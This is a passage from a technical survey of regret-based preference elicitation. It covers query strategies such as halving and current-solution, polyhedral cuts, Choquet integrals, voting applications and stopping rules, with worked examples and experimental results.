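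They therefore tried two shortcuts. One starts with the current solution and keeps adding whichever rival causes the largest setwise regret. For two options, this is the current-solution strategy. The other, query iteration, repeats step 2 of the proof, replacing each option in the set with the best recommendation for a person who picked it, until the set stops changing. The final set is never worse than the starting set, but it may not be the best one. For example, query iteration stops immediately if it starts from A and B, and never finds A and C, because A is already the best recommendation for people who prefer A, and B is the best for people who prefer B.

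In simulations, both shortcuts lost little compared with the exact method and usually took under three seconds to choose a pair. On a database of 187 rental flats, they reduced regret about as well as the exact method. On the 81 items, the exact method did well for about 20 questions and then fell behind query iteration. On randomly generated product configurations, it led for about 30 rounds before both shortcuts overtook it. Viappiani and Boutilier suspect that many sets tied for the best score in the 81-item problem, so the exact method would have had no way to identify the more informative ones. The exact method's guarantee also covers only the next question, so it may not reduce regret the most over a long series.

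Showing more options at a time shortened the interviews. With the rental flats, the shortcuts needed about 35 questions on average to bring minimax regret to zero when each question showed three flats, and about 20 when it showed five. The simulated users had found their best flat earlier, after about 25 questions with three flats and about 10 with five. For the first 35 rounds, a system that showed the three flats with the smallest individual maximum regrets cut minimax regret no faster than one that showed random flats.

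Toffano and colleagues speed up each rating by checking corner points, and they also avoid rating many of the sets. Their program records the best set so far and a collection of sample utility functions. For each sample, it lists the options that fall short of the best option by less than the lowest setwise regret found so far. A better set must contain at least one option from every list. A SAT solver, software that checks whether a group of logical conditions can all be true at once, then tests whether a partly built set can still be completed to meet this requirement. If it cannot, the program skips every set that begins with the same options.

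For the flats, suppose the program has rated the pair A and B, found a regret of 2, and has samples at w = 0 and w = 1. At w = 0, flat C scores 9 and B scores 7, so only C is less than 2 points from the best. At w = 1, only A is that close. A better pair must therefore be A and C, so the program never has to rate the pair B and C.

With 50 options and four criteria, this method found the best pair in 0.19 seconds on average, compared with 425 seconds for a direct search that solved linear programs for every pair. For sets of three, the times were 0.63 seconds and almost two hours. With 500 options at the start, choosing the first comparison took 16 seconds. After three answers, choosing the next took 1.4 seconds, because only about 140 options were still worth considering. For the Boston houses, with 14 criteria, finding the best pair took 61 seconds and the best three took 182, while finding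 the best four was not feasible. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the set and appears to do so with the number of criteria. The myopically best comparison is therefore practical to compute for a few hundred options and a handful of criteria.

### Planning several questions together

The best single question may not belong to the best pair of questions. Suppose the person looking for a flat must answer two questions on a paper form, so the second can't depend on the first answer. "A or C?" is the best question on its own, but pairing it with either of the other comparisons still leaves a worst-case regret of 1.5. Asking "A or B?" and "B or C?" together always identifies the best flat.

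Wang and Boutilier suggested approximating this kind of foresight with little computation by asking about the corner points of the regions in which each option is best. They had not yet tested the idea. For the flats, those regions meet at w = 1/4 and w = 5/8, which correspond to these two questions.

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) choose K comparisons in advance to minimize the regret that remains after the least helpful combination of answers, assuming the system then makes the best recommendation it can. A fixed list suits interviews without a computer and studies in which everyone must answer the same questions.

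With 25 options there are 300 possible comparisons and more than 10¹⁸ ways to choose ten of them. Each list of ten has 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and the system may need a different recommendation for each combination. Vayanos and colleagues prove that rating a single list is NP-hard even with only two options to recommend, so no known method is fast in every case.

They write the problem as a single program with continuous and 0–1 variables, then solve it by a form of constraint generation that uses combinations of answers in place of rivals. The solver finds the best list of questions for a few combinations, searches for the combination on which that list performs worst, adds it and repeats. Extra constraints stop the solver from examining the same questions in a different order. In tests that used the maximin rule instead of regret, these techniques together made the calculation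 135 times faster on average.

For longer lists, they also use a shortcut that fixes the best K questions before adding another. It came within about 2% of the best value on average in the maximin tests. It would fail badly on the flats, because it would fix "A or C?" first and never reach the pair of questions that settles the choice.

The same work proves that if any blend of two available options is also available, no list of questions, however long, improves the worst case under maximin. The safest recommendation before the questions has the same guarantee as the one the system would make after the least helpful answers. The theorem does not extend to minimax regret.

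On random problems, planned lists of questions left an average worst-case normalized regret of 0.51, against 0.66 for random lists. Planning took about 26 minutes on average. Under maximin, where the problems were larger, planning time rose from 35 seconds for one question to more than two hours for ten, and the gains shrank. Guaranteed utility, on a scale from 0 for no questions to 1 for full knowledge, was 0.62 after one question, 0.62 after two, 0.72 after five and 0.78 after ten.

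Vayanos and colleagues also applied the method to choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. They used historical records of 22,165 adults to estimate how 25 candidate policies would perform on 17 attributes covering effectiveness, fairness and ease of interpretation. One well-chosen question left less worst-case regret than ten random questions typically did. The researchers simulated the answers in this test instead of asking policymakers.

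When the system can see each answer before asking the next question, full planning becomes harder still, since the plan must cover every possible answer at every stage. Vayanos and colleagues instead choose each question as if it were the last. If people answer accurately and the system may ask about any option it can recommend, this amounts to choosing comparisons by their maximin improvement score. By Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem, the system can then ask the user to compare the two options that form the best pair to recommend.

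With this one-step rule, the highest regret that remained for any of the 50 simulated people in each problem averaged 0.38 over ten questions, compared with 0.58 for the best of four published alternatives and 0.77 for random questions. In the housing problem, the rule recommended the person's best policy in every simulation after seven questions when the answers were consistent.

In the auctions, by contrast, the same score stalled within five questions, probably because each question concerned the utility of a single bundle and revealed nothing about the others, much like the questions about restaurants. A comparison between two housing policies constrains weights that affect all 25 policies, so either answer is more likely to reduce regret.

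## What does the halving strategy ask, and what does it guarantee?

Under the halving strategy, the system finds the unknown score with the widest interval and asks whether its true value is above the midpoint. This avoids scoring every possible question, which is slow. Boutilier and colleagues call the rule "halve largest gap" and prove a limit on the number of questions it needs.

### How interval widths limit regret

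The gap of a score is its upper bound minus its lower bound. The span of a factor is the largest gap among its scores, and maxspan is the sum of all the factors' spans.

The two houses in the earlier example have the same bedrooms and garage (worth 50 to 90) but different yards (10 to 20 for the small one, 15 to 40 for the one with a pool). The gap for the bedrooms and garage is 40, and the gaps for the yards are 10 and 25. The yard factor's span is the larger of its two gaps, 25, so maxspan is 40 + 25 = 65.

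Minimax regret never exceeds maxspan. The proof has four steps:

1. Let o be the available option whose utility has the highest upper bound. Here it is the house with the pool, which could be worth 130.
2. A rival can beat o by at most the rival's upper bound minus o's lower bound.
3. No rival has a higher upper bound than o, so this difference is at most o's own upper bound minus its own lower bound.
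4. That is the sum of o's gaps, one from each factor, and no gap is wider than its factor's span. So the maximum regret of o is at most maxspan, and minimax regret cannot be higher than the maximum regret of o.

The limit can be very loose. The shared bedrooms and garage cancel, so a person who gets the house with the pool loses at most 20 − 15 = 5. Minimax regret is 5, although maxspan is 65.

### Counting the questions

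Asking about the midpoint between a score's upper and lower bounds halves the gap between them, whichever answer the person gives. Let n be the number of unknown scores and G the widest initial gap. While any gap is wider than G/2, the system won't ask again about a score whose gap is already G/2 or less. So after at most n questions, no gap is wider than G/2.

Boutilier and colleagues conclude that maxspan at least halves with every n questions. If it starts at m, it is at most m/2ᵏ after k rounds of n questions, and minimax regret is no higher. To bring minimax regret down to a level ε, the system therefore needs at most

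n · log₂(m/ε)

questions, with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number.

For example, suppose a product has five features with two levels each, and each level has a score between 0 and 16. Then n is 10 and maxspan is 5 × 16 = 80. Reaching a regret of 5 takes at most 10 × log₂(80/5) = 40 questions.

| Questions answered | Widest gap | Maxspan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 8 | 40 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
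| 30 | 2 | 10 |
| 40 | 1 | 5 |

A stricter target adds few questions, since going from 5 to 2.5 takes only ten more. The number of unknown scores matters much more. The real-estate problem has 160 of them, so the formula allows 160 questions for each halving of the limit, or 640 to cut it to a sixteenth.

The proof fails when the gaps are very unequal, because the widest gap always halves within n questions but maxspan may not. Suppose one feature has four levels with scores between 0 and 10, and another has two levels with scores between 0 and 4. Then n is 6 and maxspan is 14, so six questions should reduce minimax regret to 7 or less. The system uses the first four questions to halve the wide intervals, and the next two to halve two of them again. If every answer is "no", two levels of the first feature could still be worth anything from 0 to 5, and both levels of the second anything from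 0 to 4, so minimax regret is 9.

The formula does hold if each factor has a single unknown score, if there is only one factor, or if the widest gap starts at less than twice the narrowest. Replacing m with the number of factors times the widest gap makes it hold in every case. In this example, that raises m from 14 to 20, and the formula gives 12 questions instead of 6.

### When the limit is exact

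In the 40-question example, suppose that every combination of levels is available. Whichever product the system recommends, each of its levels could be worth 0 and each alternative 16, so minimax regret is exactly 80. If the person answers "no" to the first ten questions, every score lies between 0 and 8, and minimax regret is 40. Every further ten questions halve regret again, so it never reaches zero. Boutilier and colleagues use this kind of problem, with equal gaps and no impossible products, to show that the limit can be tight.

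A person who always answers "no" here must value every level at 0, so they are indifferent between all the products and their true regret is zero whatever the system recommends. The guarantee is therefore weakest for such a person.

The limit is usually looser when factors share features. The widest gap in one factor may require a pool while the widest gap in another requires no pool, so no house can have both gaps. Boutilier and colleagues note that the limit would still be valid if the system counted only consistent combinations, or only products that exist. Finding maxspan would then require solving an optimization problem, whereas the simple version needs only the list of bounds.

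### Questions that cannot affect the choice

For the two houses, the bedrooms and garage have the widest interval, so the system first asks whether they are worth more than 70. Both houses have them, so minimax regret stays at 5 whatever the answer.

The rule can also lead the system to ask about products that don't exist. If a luxury sedan with a four-cylinder engine has the widest interval, the system asks the person to value it even though no agency rents one. Boutilier and colleagues blame this for the strategy's poor results in their experiments. They also tried a variant that finds the available product with the widest total interval, then asks about whichever of that product's scores has the widest interval. This variant did significantly better on rental cars.

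The flats example has no impossible options, but the rule can still ask one more question than necessary. The only unknown is the weight w on quiet, so the system first asks whether w is above 1/2. Minimax regret falls from 3 to 1 after "yes" and to 2 after "no". After "no", the system asks about 1/4, the weight at which flat B overtakes flat C, so either answer settles the choice.

After "yes", the system asks about 3/4. If the answer is "no", regret is still 1, because A is 1 point worse than B if w = 1/2 and B is 1 point worse than A if w = 3/4. A third question, about 5/8, determines which option is better. If the system had asked about 5/8 right after the first "yes", two questions would have been enough. The halving strategy uses only the width of the interval and ignores the points where one option overtakes another.

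### Cutting a set of weights

With several weights, the possible weight vectors form a region instead of an interval, and each comparison cuts the region with a plane. A small region means low regret for any list of options. If every possible weight vector is within distance r of some central vector, and the system recommends the best option for that central vector, no rival can be better by more than r times the distance between the two options' score vectors.

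Market researchers developed methods for shrinking this region. In conjoint analysis, people choose between made-up products, and their choices are used to estimate how much each feature is worth to them. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) presents methods that choose each question based on the person's earlier answers. The methods are named for the polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, that contains the weights still possible.

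The halving strategy avoids pairs in which one product is better on every feature, because the answer would reveal nothing. It also aims for a plane that splits the polyhedron about evenly. If all the remaining points are equally likely, an even split leaves half the volume on average, whereas a 90–10 split leaves 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Many planes split the polyhedron evenly, but one that runs along its length would leave a long, thin region in which one combination of weights is still very uncertain. The strategy therefore cuts through the centre and across the longest axis.

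If the polyhedron is a box, the polyhedral method cuts its longest side at the midpoint, so Boutilier and colleagues describe the halving strategy as a special case of that method.

Toubia and colleagues use the analytic centre, the point that maximizes the product of its distances to the faces, which is also their estimate of the person's weights. In their simulations the method did well in many settings, particularly when people answered accurately and differed a lot from one another. They also used the method with 354 people who chose between executive education programmes online. Each question showed four programmes, so one answer gave three comparisons.

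### A guarantee before asking or a certificate afterwards

The halving strategy has a limit on the number of questions, which the system can calculate before the interview starts. The original polyhedral method has no such limit. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) give two reasons in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. First, the method picks the products by solving optimization problems, so the plane between them may not be perpendicular to the longest axis, and two successive cuts can be nearly parallel. Second, it picks its cuts using an ellipsoid drawn around the polyhedron, which doesn't control how far the most distant weights are from the centre.

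Wei and colleagues choose the cuts first and then solve equations to find a pair of products that produces each one. In every round, the system finds the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron and makes perpendicular cuts through its centre, one for each free weight. With two free weights, the ball is a disc and the two cuts leave at most a quarter of it. A quarter-disc of radius r fits inside a circle of radius about 0.71r. With n free weights, each round multiplies the ball's radius by at most √(1 − 1/n).

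The number of questions in this guarantee grows roughly with the square of n, because each round has n cuts and shrinks the ball less when n is large. With five free weights, halving the radius can take seven rounds, or 35 questions. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with linear utilities, the new method converged about as well as the original. Unlike the original, it lets the system calculate a limit on the number of questions in advance.

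Zilberstein and colleagues also use cuts through the analytic centre. Their system finds the direction in which the weights seem most uncertain and moves the centre both ways along it to create two hypothetical outcomes, which would be equally good if the centre were the true weight vector. After each answer it measures the width of the remaining region, and the person's weights must be within that distance of its estimate. This is an *ex post* certificate, available only after the answers are in. An *ex ante* guarantee would limit the number of questions beforehand.

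An interview can stall if its method has no *ex ante* guarantee. Zilberstein and colleagues report that their cutting method sometimes stalls when high accuracy is required, so after a fixed number of cuts they switch to a slower method that has a guarantee. In simulations with six weights, the slower method alone needed over 100 questions at high accuracy, while cutting alone needed up to about 50.

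Minimax regret, recalculated after each answer, is itself an *ex post* certificate. The halving strategy therefore offers both *ex ante* and *ex post* assurance, and the system can stop as soon as the regret is low enough, even if the formula allows many more questions.

Other recent work applies polyhedral cuts to nonlinear utility functions. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) adapts them to curved functions of a single quantity, such as money. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, apply them to cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses separately and distort probabilities. They replace each curve with straight segments and treat the rise over each segment as an unknown weight. Because the value and probability curves are multiplied together,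 they design special questions whose answers still give flat cuts. Wei and colleagues let the system add more segments as it learns, and they ask only about amounts at the ends of segments, so that the approximation cannot reverse the preference an answer implies.

### The fewest questions that could be enough

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that no method can always learn d weights to within ε using fewer than some constant times d · log(1/ε) comparisons. The argument counts possible answers:

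1. Choose a set of weight vectors so far apart that no single estimate can be within ε of two of them. The set can contain about (1/ε)ᵈ⁻¹ vectors, apart from a constant factor.
2. Each comparison has at most three answers, because the person may prefer either option or neither. Q questions can therefore produce at most 3^Q different records of answers.
3. If there are fewer records than weight vectors, two vectors must produce the same record. The method then gives the same estimate for both, and at least one of those estimates is wrong.

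With six weights and ε = 0.05, there are about 20⁵ = 3.2 million vectors if we ignore the constant. It takes 14 questions to produce that many records.

The method in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) comes close to this limit. It runs a binary search along one direction at a time. The weights add up to 1, so six weights leave five free directions. For each direction, the system constructs two hypothetical options whose comparison cuts the remaining range in half, repeating this until the range is narrow enough. The true weights then lie in a cube whose centre is within ε of every corner. With exact halving and the same ε, this takes at most five questions in each direction, or 25 altogether. In general, the method needs on the order of d · log(√d/ε) questions.

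Ge and colleagues also show that the system must be able to choose the questions. If someone else supplies the pairs, and one option in every pair is better on all features, even an unlimited number of accurate answers would reveal nothing about the weights.

The lower limit applies to learning the weights, but choosing from a fixed list can take far fewer questions. Zilberstein and colleagues show that if every conceivable mix of outcomes were available, the worst-case regret of an estimate would be half the square of its distance from the furthest weight vector still possible. Low regret would then require knowing the weights well. With a short list of options, worst-case regret can be zero while the weights are still uncertain. For example, choosing flat B has zero worst-case regret once the weight on quiet is known to be between 1/4 and 5/8.

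## What does the current-solution strategy ask, and how few questions does it need?

The current-solution strategy (CS), which Boutilier and colleagues tested alongside halving, is a simple way to avoid many questions that can't affect the choice. It asks only about the current solution and the witness, because minimax regret is the most by which the witness could beat the current solution.

### Bound queries about two options

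The system applies the halving rule to a much shorter list, containing only the scores that belong to the current solution or its witness. It picks the score with the widest interval and asks whether its true value is above the interval's midpoint.

The utilities of the three houses lie between 60 and 85, 50 and 100, and 40 and 70. The second house is the current solution, with a maximum regret of 35, and the first is its witness. The second house has the wider interval of the two, so the system asks whether it is worth more than 75.

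- If the answer is "yes", the second house is worth at least 75 and the first at most 85, so minimax regret falls to 10.
- If the answer is "no", the second house could still be worth 50 and the first 85, so the pairwise regret between them stays at 35. But the second house is now a weaker rival to the first, whose own maximum regret drops from 40 to 15. The first house becomes the current solution, and minimax regret falls to 15.

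If an answer raises the lower bound of a score in the current solution or lowers the upper bound of a score in the witness, it cuts the pairwise regret by half the width of that score's interval. The opposite answer leaves the pairwise regret unchanged, but minimax regret may still fall because another option becomes the better recommendation, as happened after "no". Cutting the pairwise regret doesn't always lower minimax regret, because a different rival may cause just as much regret.

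The rule can waste a question when the two options share a score. For the two houses with different yards, the house with the pool is the current solution and the house with the small yard is its witness. The widest interval is for the bedrooms and garage, which both houses share, so the system would start with the same useless question as under halving. If it skipped shared scores, it would ask whether the yard with the pool is worth more than 27.5. A "yes" would settle the choice, because the small yard is worth at most 20.

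The strategy also doesn't stall where some of the myopic scores did. If the person says "no" about one of the three restaurants, that restaurant's interval is no longer the widest, so the system asks about another, and regret falls to 0.5 after the second answer.

Boutilier and colleagues describe CS as more heuristic than halving and prove no limit on its number of questions. A limit nevertheless follows from the definitions:

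1. The witness can't be better than the current solution under every function in U. If it were, its own maximum regret would be lower, and the system would recommend it instead.
2. Minimax regret therefore can't exceed the combined width of the intervals of the two options' scores.
3. With K factors, the two options have at most 2K scores. If minimax regret is still above ε, at least one of these intervals is wider than ε/2K, and the system asks about the widest.
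4. If no interval starts wider than G, the system can ask about any one score at most log₂(2KG/ε) times, rounded up, before its interval is too narrow to come up again.

With n unknown scores, the interview takes at most n · log₂(2KG/ε) questions, with the logarithm rounded up. This is n more than the limit for halving. In the earlier example with ten scores, the limit is 50 questions instead of 40.

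### Comparing the current solution with its witness

With comparison queries, the system asks whether the person prefers the current solution or the witness. If they prefer the current solution, the answer rules out the utility function the adversary chose, and the pairwise regret between the two options falls to zero. Minimax regret usually falls too, but the next most damaging rival limits how far. If they prefer the witness, minimax regret is not guaranteed to fall, though the answer usually rules out a large part of U.

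In the flats example, the current solution is B and its witness is A, so the system asks "B or A?". As before, if the user answers A, the process ends with a regret of 0. If the user answers B, the regret is 2 and the system has to ask one more question.

If all weights are equally likely, starting with "B or A?" takes 1.625 questions on average, while starting with "A or C?" takes 2. CS therefore does better here when the system must find the best flat. It does worse when a regret of 1.5 is good enough, because "A or C?" guarantees that level of regret after one answer.

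Neither answer to a query can contradict what the person said before. In a bound query, the midpoint lies inside the interval that the earlier answers left open. For a comparison, Boutilier and colleagues argue that some function in U makes the witness better, because minimax regret is above zero. Some function also makes the current solution at least as good, because otherwise the witness would be better under every function in U and the system would recommend it. So U still contains at least one function whichever option the person picks.

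### Cheaper ways to pick the two options

Finding the current solution is the slow part of the calculation, so Boutilier and colleagues also tried strategies that avoid it. In the optimistic-pessimistic strategy, the system finds the available option with the highest upper bound on its utility and the one with the highest lower bound, then asks about the widest interval among their scores. The first option replaces the witness, because an adversary would pick a rival that might be worth a lot. The second replaces the current solution, because a cautious choice is an option that can't be worth very little. Among the three houses, these are the second and the first, so the question is the same as under CS. The system finds each option with one ordinary optimization, without searching for the worst rival.

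The second-best strategy starts from the two options with the highest upper bounds on utility. Ideally the system would ask whether the first option is worth more than the runner-up could be. A "yes" would prove the first option optimal, and a "no" would lower the highest utility available to the adversary. But people answer questions about single factors, so the system has to split this question into several smaller ones.

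The most-uncertain-state strategy is halving restricted to available products. The myopically optimal strategy considers the midpoint question for every score and computes the minimax regret that would follow each of its two answers. It then asks the question with the lowest average. This takes so much computation that Boutilier and colleagues used it only on small problems, as a benchmark.

### The 2006 experiments

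Boutilier and colleagues compared six strategies on every problem: halving, CS, CS limited to five seconds of computation per question, optimistic-pessimistic, second-best and most-uncertain-state. All the questions were bound queries. In each of 45 trials per problem, they simulated a user by drawing a random utility function within the starting bounds, and this user answered every question correctly. They drew the values either evenly across each interval or from a bell curve centred on its midpoint, but the strategies did not use these distributions.

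On the small problems, which had ten features and ten factors, both versions of the current-solution strategy and the optimistic-pessimistic strategy reduced minimax regret almost as fast as the myopically optimal strategy. Asking about the two competing options therefore worked nearly as well as evaluating every midpoint question.

The table shows the results of CS on the two realistic problems. Regret is given as a percentage of the best achievable utility, and the researchers set the starting bounds themselves.

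| Problem | Regret at the start | Regret later | Seconds per question, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 18% | Under 2% after 80 questions, almost zero after 160 | 83 |
| Real estate | 40% | Under 5% after about 120 questions | 14 |

The five-second limit had practically no effect on the number of questions for either the houses or the cars. The optimistic-pessimistic strategy took 0.1 seconds per question, not counting the occasional calculation of minimax regret to decide whether to stop. It performed nearly as well as CS on the cars and almost identically on the houses. On larger random problems, with 25 features and 20 factors, it did slightly better than CS, but the difference was not statistically significant.

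Whether 80 questions is few depends on the number of unknown scores, and the published figures conflict. For the car-rental problem, the 2006 article gives 435 unknown scores where it covers computing times and 150 where it covers elicitation. *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, an earlier conference version of the same experiments by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, also gives 150 for the cars, but it gives 100 for real estate where the later article gives 160. Even with only 150 unknown scores for the cars, 80 questions is about one for every two scores. Learning a single score to within a tenth of its starting interval would take four yes-or-no questions, so learning all 150 to that precision would take 600.

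Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 questions is a lot for an ordinary purchase, but consider it reasonable for high-stakes configuration problems. For someone renting a car, the early questions matter more because they reduce regret fastest.

On the cars, halving did far worse than CS and wasted questions on combinations that no agency rents. The most-uncertain-state strategy avoids those questions but still did much worse than CS, so unavailable combinations can't be the whole explanation. A car may have a very wide interval but be neither a good recommendation nor likely to be much better than the recommended car, and narrowing its interval then does little to improve the choice. The second-best strategy made almost no progress because the small questions were slow to lower the upper bound of the most promising product. On the houses, halving and most-uncertain-state did reasonably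 well, but still worse than CS.

These results measure minimax regret, not true regret, and no real person took part. Boutilier and colleagues proposed the comparison version and expected it to work well, but didn't test it in these experiments.

### Giving each question a score

Braziunas and Boutilier extended CS to their model of factor weights and local values. Choosing the value with the widest interval works poorly in this model, because uncertainty about a value matters little when its factor has a small weight. They therefore score a bound query on a local value by multiplying the factor's weight in the adversary's current utility function, the net number of times the value counts in the difference between the witness and the current solution, and half the width of the value's interval.

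Suppose one value lies between 0.2 and 0.8 in a factor with weight 10, another lies between 0 and 1 in a factor with weight 4, and each counts once. A question about the first value scores 10 × 0.3 = 3 and a question about the second scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the system asks about the first, even though its interval is narrower. A value that cancels between the two options counts zero times, so it scores zero, which removes the problem with shared scores.

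The possible pairs of values for two local outcomes form a rectangle, and the answer to a comparison cuts it along the line where the two values are equal. If the cut removes the point that the adversary had chosen, the adversary must move to one end of the segment of that line inside the rectangle. The comparison's score is the resulting fall in regret, multiplied by the factor's weight. This puts comparisons on the same scale as bound queries and questions about whole products, so the system can ask whichever question scores highest.

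They tested this on their version of the car-rental problem and on their apartment database, with 20 simulated users for each. On the car problem, every strategy except the one restricted to local comparisons cut regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in under 40 questions. Local comparisons were very effective for about the first ten questions and then fell behind, so it could make sense to start an interview with these easy comparisons and switch to gambles later. Only strategies that included questions about whole products brought regret to zero.

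### Choosing a voter as well as a question

In an election the system must also decide whom to ask. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, apply minimax regret to voting rules that need each voter's full ranking. Their main example is the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. The system knows part of each voter's ranking, and the adversary fills in the rest. The regret of electing a candidate is the largest number of points by which another candidate could be ahead.

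The system first finds the current solution a and the witness w, then looks for the voter whose answer could do most to shrink the possible lead of w over a. There are three situations:

- If nobody knows which of the two a voter prefers, the system considers asking that voter directly. Suppose there are ten candidates and the voter has said nothing. The adversary ranks w first and a last, which gives w a lead of nine points. If the voter says they prefer a, the adversary can do no better than put a just above w, so w is now one point behind. The answer is worth ten points.
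- If the voter prefers w, the adversary puts as many other candidates as possible between the two. The system looks for a comparison that would move the largest number of them out of the gap.
- If the voter prefers a, the adversary puts as few as possible between them, and the system looks for a comparison that would force more into the gap.

Lu and Boutilier prove that this method never produces a question whose answer is already known, and that it always ends with a winner. If regret were above zero and no voter had a useful question left, the point difference between a and w would be known in every ranking. Then w would certainly be ahead of a, and the system would not be recommending a.

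Tests of the method used rankings of ten kinds of sushi and complete ballots from the Dublin North constituency in the 2002 Irish election, which had 12 candidates. The table gives the average number of questions per voter needed to prove who won. The questions were either comparisons or requests for the voter's next favourite.

| Strategy | Sushi, comparisons | Election, comparisons | Sushi, next favourite | Election, next favourite |
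|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-solution | 11.82 | 18.57 | 3.40 | 5.47 |
| Volumetric | 20.64 | 31.82 | 4.18 | 6.91 |
| Random | 20.63 | 31.22 | 5.50 | 8.38 |

The volumetric strategy is the counterpart of halving. With comparisons, it asks whichever question is sure to reveal the most about a voter's ranking, whether or not the answer matters for the result. This did no better than asking at random, and it needed only slightly fewer comparisons than sorting the complete rankings, which takes 25 for the sushi and 33 for the election. With next favourites, it asks everyone for their first choice, then their second, and so on.

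CS had an even larger advantage early on. In the election data, it cut regret to 18% of its starting level after 5.82 comparisons per voter, while the volumetric strategy needed 25.77 and random questions 24.03. Choosing each question took a few milliseconds.

The savings depend on voters having similar preferences. Lu and Boutilier also simulated electorates of 100 voters and 20 candidates. The system needed more questions when the rankings were spread more evenly over all possible orders, and with almost uniformly random rankings it had to learn nearly all of them. The sushi and election results suggest that real preferences are less random than that.

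The same approach works for electing several candidates at once, when each voter cares about their favourite among the winners. Exact regret takes much more computation here, so the system builds the group one candidate at a time and asks about the last candidate added and the witness against that candidate. With 100 voters choosing three kinds of sushi, regret reached zero after about 20 comparisons per voter and was close to zero after about 10. For a group of four in the Irish election, the figures were 15 and 8. Random questions took 25 comparisons per voter to reach zero for the sushi and 22 for the Irish election.

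The current-solution strategy has to be modified for the egalitarian voting rule, which judges each candidate by the lowest place any voter gives them. If two voters might each put the current solution last, neither voter's answer alone can improve its worst case, so no question has any immediate value. Lu and Boutilier then have the system ask a random question or one that would make a later answer useful, as in the three-restaurant example.

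### When a weighted sum is the wrong model

All of these methods assume that the system has the right form of utility function. Suppose flat B scored 5 on both quiet and closeness instead of 7. B would still be the current solution at the start, with A as its witness. If a person who likes balance says they prefer B to A, the system infers that the weight on quiet is at most 3/8. C is the best flat throughout that range, so the system recommends C with a maximum regret of zero. It never asks the person to compare B with C, although they would have chosen B. No weight makes the new flat B the best of the three.

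A Choquet integral can represent a preference for balance. It gives a weight to every group of criteria, and the weights of separate criteria don't have to add up to 1. Flat A scores at least 2 on both criteria, so it is worth 2 plus its extra 8 points of quiet multiplied by the weight of quiet. If quiet and closeness each have a weight of 0.3, then A is worth 2 + 8 × 0.3 = 4.4, C is worth 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and the balanced flat is worth 5.

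The drawback is the number of unknown weights, one for each of 1,022 groups when there are ten criteria. In *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Decision Making*, Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani narrow the search by considering only questions about the weights that the values of the current solution and its witness depend on. Each option's value depends on at most nine of the unknown weights, so there are at most 18 to ask about.

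In each question, the person chooses between two options. One has the top score on every criterion in the group and the bottom score on the rest, and the other has the same intermediate score on every criterion. The question is therefore a bound query on the group's weight. The system sets the intermediate score by maximin improvement, or by expected improvement when no question is certain to reduce regret, so the method combines the current-solution strategy with the myopic scores.

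Benabbou and colleagues compared this Choquet method with CS on a weighted sum, in tests with 100 options, ten criteria and simulated users. Within 20 questions, both methods recommended an option whose true regret averaged under 10% of the largest possible. For users who liked balanced options, the Choquet method's recommendations had lower true regret at every step. More questions can't fix the weighted-sum method for these users, because some of their favorite options aren't optimal under any set of weights.

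### When the options are too many to list

Some problems have too many options to list, such as choosing about 50 of 100 projects to fund, judged by several criteria. For these problems, RIGA, a genetic algorithm by Benabbou and colleagues, works with a small, changing sample of options. It generates possible weights for the criteria and finds a good option for each set of weights. It then asks the person to compare the current solution with its witness in the sample, and continues until regret within the sample falls below the tolerance. Next it keeps the options most like the winner, mixes their weights to create new ones, and repeats the process.

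Their experiments also tested plain CS on the full list of options that no other option beats on every criterion. The table shows the average number of questions in a knapsack problem, which involves choosing from 100 items within a capacity limit when the weights of the criteria are unknown. The shortfall is the gap in value between the recommended option and the best one, as a percentage of the best value.

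| Criteria | Questions, full list | Questions, RIGA | Shortfall, full list | Shortfall, RIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 0.12% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 25.7 | 13.1 | 0.14% | 0.44% |
| 6 | 32.7 | 14.1 | 0.19% | 0.71% |

RIGA took less than half a second, while plain CS on the full list took two to six minutes. RIGA also asked fewer questions, but the comparison favors it because it used a tolerance of 0.5 and plain CS used 0.01. With five criteria and a tolerance of zero, RIGA needed about 43 questions, more than plain CS on the full list. Its regret guarantee is also weaker because it covers only the options in the sample.

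The number of questions depended heavily on the form of the utility function. With four criteria, plain CS on the full list needed 17.4 questions for a weighted sum and 61.9 for a Choquet integral that allowed pairs of criteria to interact. With five criteria, the Choquet version exceeded the 30-minute time limit. A designer who uses a Choquet integral to avoid confidently recommending flat C to someone who likes balance may therefore have to ask that person several times as many questions.

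## When should the questions stop?

The length of an interview depends on the stopping rule as well as on the questions. RIGA, for example, needed more than three times as many questions for the same knapsack problem when its tolerance was zero instead of 0.5. The literature describes four rules, and several of them involve a threshold, which makes them easy to confuse:

- The tolerance rule stops when minimax regret falls below τ.
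- The zero-regret rule stops when minimax regret reaches zero.
- The small-gain rule stops when even the best question promises to cut regret by less than some threshold.
- The cost rule stops when another question would cost the person more than it is worth.

### What a tolerance certifies

Benabbou and colleagues describe the tolerance as the largest gap to optimality that the system will allow. When the tolerance rule stops an interview, no available option is better than the recommended one by τ or more under any utility function in U. This guarantee doesn't establish how likely a loss is or which option is best.

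Stopping at zero regret guarantees that the recommended option is the best one. Wang and Boutilier give a geometric version of this test. Each option is best in some region of the possible utility functions. Flat B's region, for example, runs from 1/4 to 5/8. Regret is zero once U lies entirely inside one region.

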